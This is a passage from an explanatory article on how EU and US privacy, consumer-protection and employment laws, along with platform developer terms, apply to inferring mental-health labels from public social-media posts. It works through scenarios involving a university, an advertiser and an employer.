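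However, the Act doesn't cover information that a company reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public. As with the GDPR's exception for public data, the question is whether this also excludes a label inferred from public posts. The Act expressly mentions inferred data, which suggests that the label stays protected, but a defendant would argue that a conclusion drawn wholly from public text is public too. The Act's wording doesn't settle this as clearly as the European rulings do.

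Nevada passed a similar law, but it covers only information that a company uses to identify someone's health status, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Connecticut added consumer health data to its general privacy law in 2023. Maryland's privacy law, in force since October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data, including consumer health data. New York's legislature passed a health privacy bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. In California, as JD Supra notes, companies have to include inferences when people ask to see their data. Californians therefore have a better chance than most Americans of finding out that a company has labeled them.

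The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023 it required BetterHelp, an online counselling company, to pay $7.8 million after alleging that the company had promised privacy and then shared clients' email addresses and answers to a health questionnaire with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. In 2024 Cerebral, another mental health company, agreed to pay more than $7 million over similar allegations and accepted a ban on using health information for most advertising.

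Both companies had obtained the information from their own clients and, according to the FTC, misled them about it. A firm that labels strangers' public posts has made those people no promises about their information. The FTC's case against Gravy Analytics, the location-data company mentioned earlier, is closer to that situation. The agency alleged that selling inferences about people's health decisions, drawn from their movements, was itself unfair. The case settled in January 2025, so no court ruled on that theory.

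### What the platforms' terms forbid

Developers who obtain posts through a platform's official interface have to accept its terms, which can be stricter than the law.

| | Inferring health | Research | Decisions about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Developers may not "derive or infer" a user's health or store the result | Allows aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, such as usernames or user IDs | Prohibits background checks |
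| Reddit | Developers may not infer sensitive characteristics such as health | Requires approval for access to data | Prohibits background checks and identifying people for targeted advertising |
| Meta | Prohibits using its data to discriminate by disability or medical condition | Lets approved researchers analyse public posts in a controlled environment | Prohibits using its data to decide who qualifies for a job, housing, insurance or credit |

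X has the clearest rule on inferred health. Its allowance for aggregate research suits studies that only count posts, but is poorly suited to many others in this field. Researchers need to link a user's posts to follow that user for a year, or to keep one person's posts from appearing in both the training and test data. Replacing usernames with random codes reduces the risk of identifying users, but under the GDPR coded records generally remain personal data for anyone who can reverse the code.

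Meta's developer terms focus on how people use the data. They would clearly forbid an insurer from using a depression label to refuse cover, but they are less explicit about creating the label.

A platform can sue a developer who breaks its developer terms or cut off their access, but the person whose posts were labelled usually can't enforce those terms. The terms also don't stop the platform from drawing its own inferences, and someone who copies a few posts by hand may never have accepted them.

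Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must give qualifying researchers access to public data for studying systemic risks, which include serious harm to users' mental wellbeing. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. A study of how a platform affects its users could qualify, but a project that only uses the platform's posts to build a better depression classifier might not.

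### A university that counts labels

Suppose a university in the EU labels 100,000 forum posts and publishes only weekly totals. The GDPR applies while the university collects and labels the posts, because they are personal data, but it doesn't cover the totals if nobody can trace them to individuals. The university can use Article 9's research exception, which requires a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards. The team should assess the risks before it starts, remove usernames as early as possible, restrict access, and delete the labels on individual posts once it has the totals. It probably doesn't have to contact every writer, as long as it publishes information about the study.

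An American university would face fewer legal obstacles. HIPAA wouldn't apply, and Washington's Act exempts public-interest research that an ethics board or similar body approves and oversees. On both continents, the platform's terms may be stricter than the law. A team using Reddit would need to check that Reddit's approval covers health labels, even if the team never intends to say anything about a particular user.

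### An advertiser that builds a segment

Suppose a company that sells sleeping aids wants a list of people whose posts suggest depression, so that it can advertise to them. In the EU, it would need each person's explicit consent to make the list, and their acceptance of a platform's general terms wouldn't be enough. Even with that consent, a platform covered by Article 26 of the Digital Services Act couldn't use the depression label to choose who sees the advertisement. If the company uploaded only email addresses, the platform might not know how the company had chosen them, but the company would still be responsible under the GDPR.

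In Washington, the company would probably need consent to make the list and a signed authorisation from each person to sell it. In a state with no comparable law, a company that used only public posts and made no false promises might face little legal risk beyond an FTC case. It would still breach X's or Reddit's terms if it had obtained the posts through their developer programmes.

### An employer that screens an applicant

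An employer in the EU would struggle to justify labelling a job applicant with a mental health condition. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who fears rejection can hardly refuse. The GDPR allows a health professional bound by secrecy to assess whether someone is fit for a job, but that is very different from secretly classifying their tweets. EU employment law also prohibits discrimination based on disability, which can include a long-lasting mental illness.

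Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, and it can still apply when an employer buys a score from another firm. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the customer relies heavily on it. A firm that sells "mental health risk" scores to employers could therefore be liable for its part in rejecting an applicant.

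In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers with at least 15 employees from asking about disabilities or requiring medical examinations before they make a job offer. It is uncertain whether running a classifier on public posts counts as either. Rejecting someone because of the result is a clearer violation. The Act can also protect people whom an employer wrongly regards as having an impairment, so an applicant falsely labeled "bipolar" may still have a claim.

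If the employer buys the report from a background-screening company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally requires the employer to get the applicant's written permission and to give them a copy before rejecting them. The applicant can then dispute the label. If a manager instead pastes the applicant's posts into a chatbot, there is no such report, and the applicant may never learn why they were rejected.
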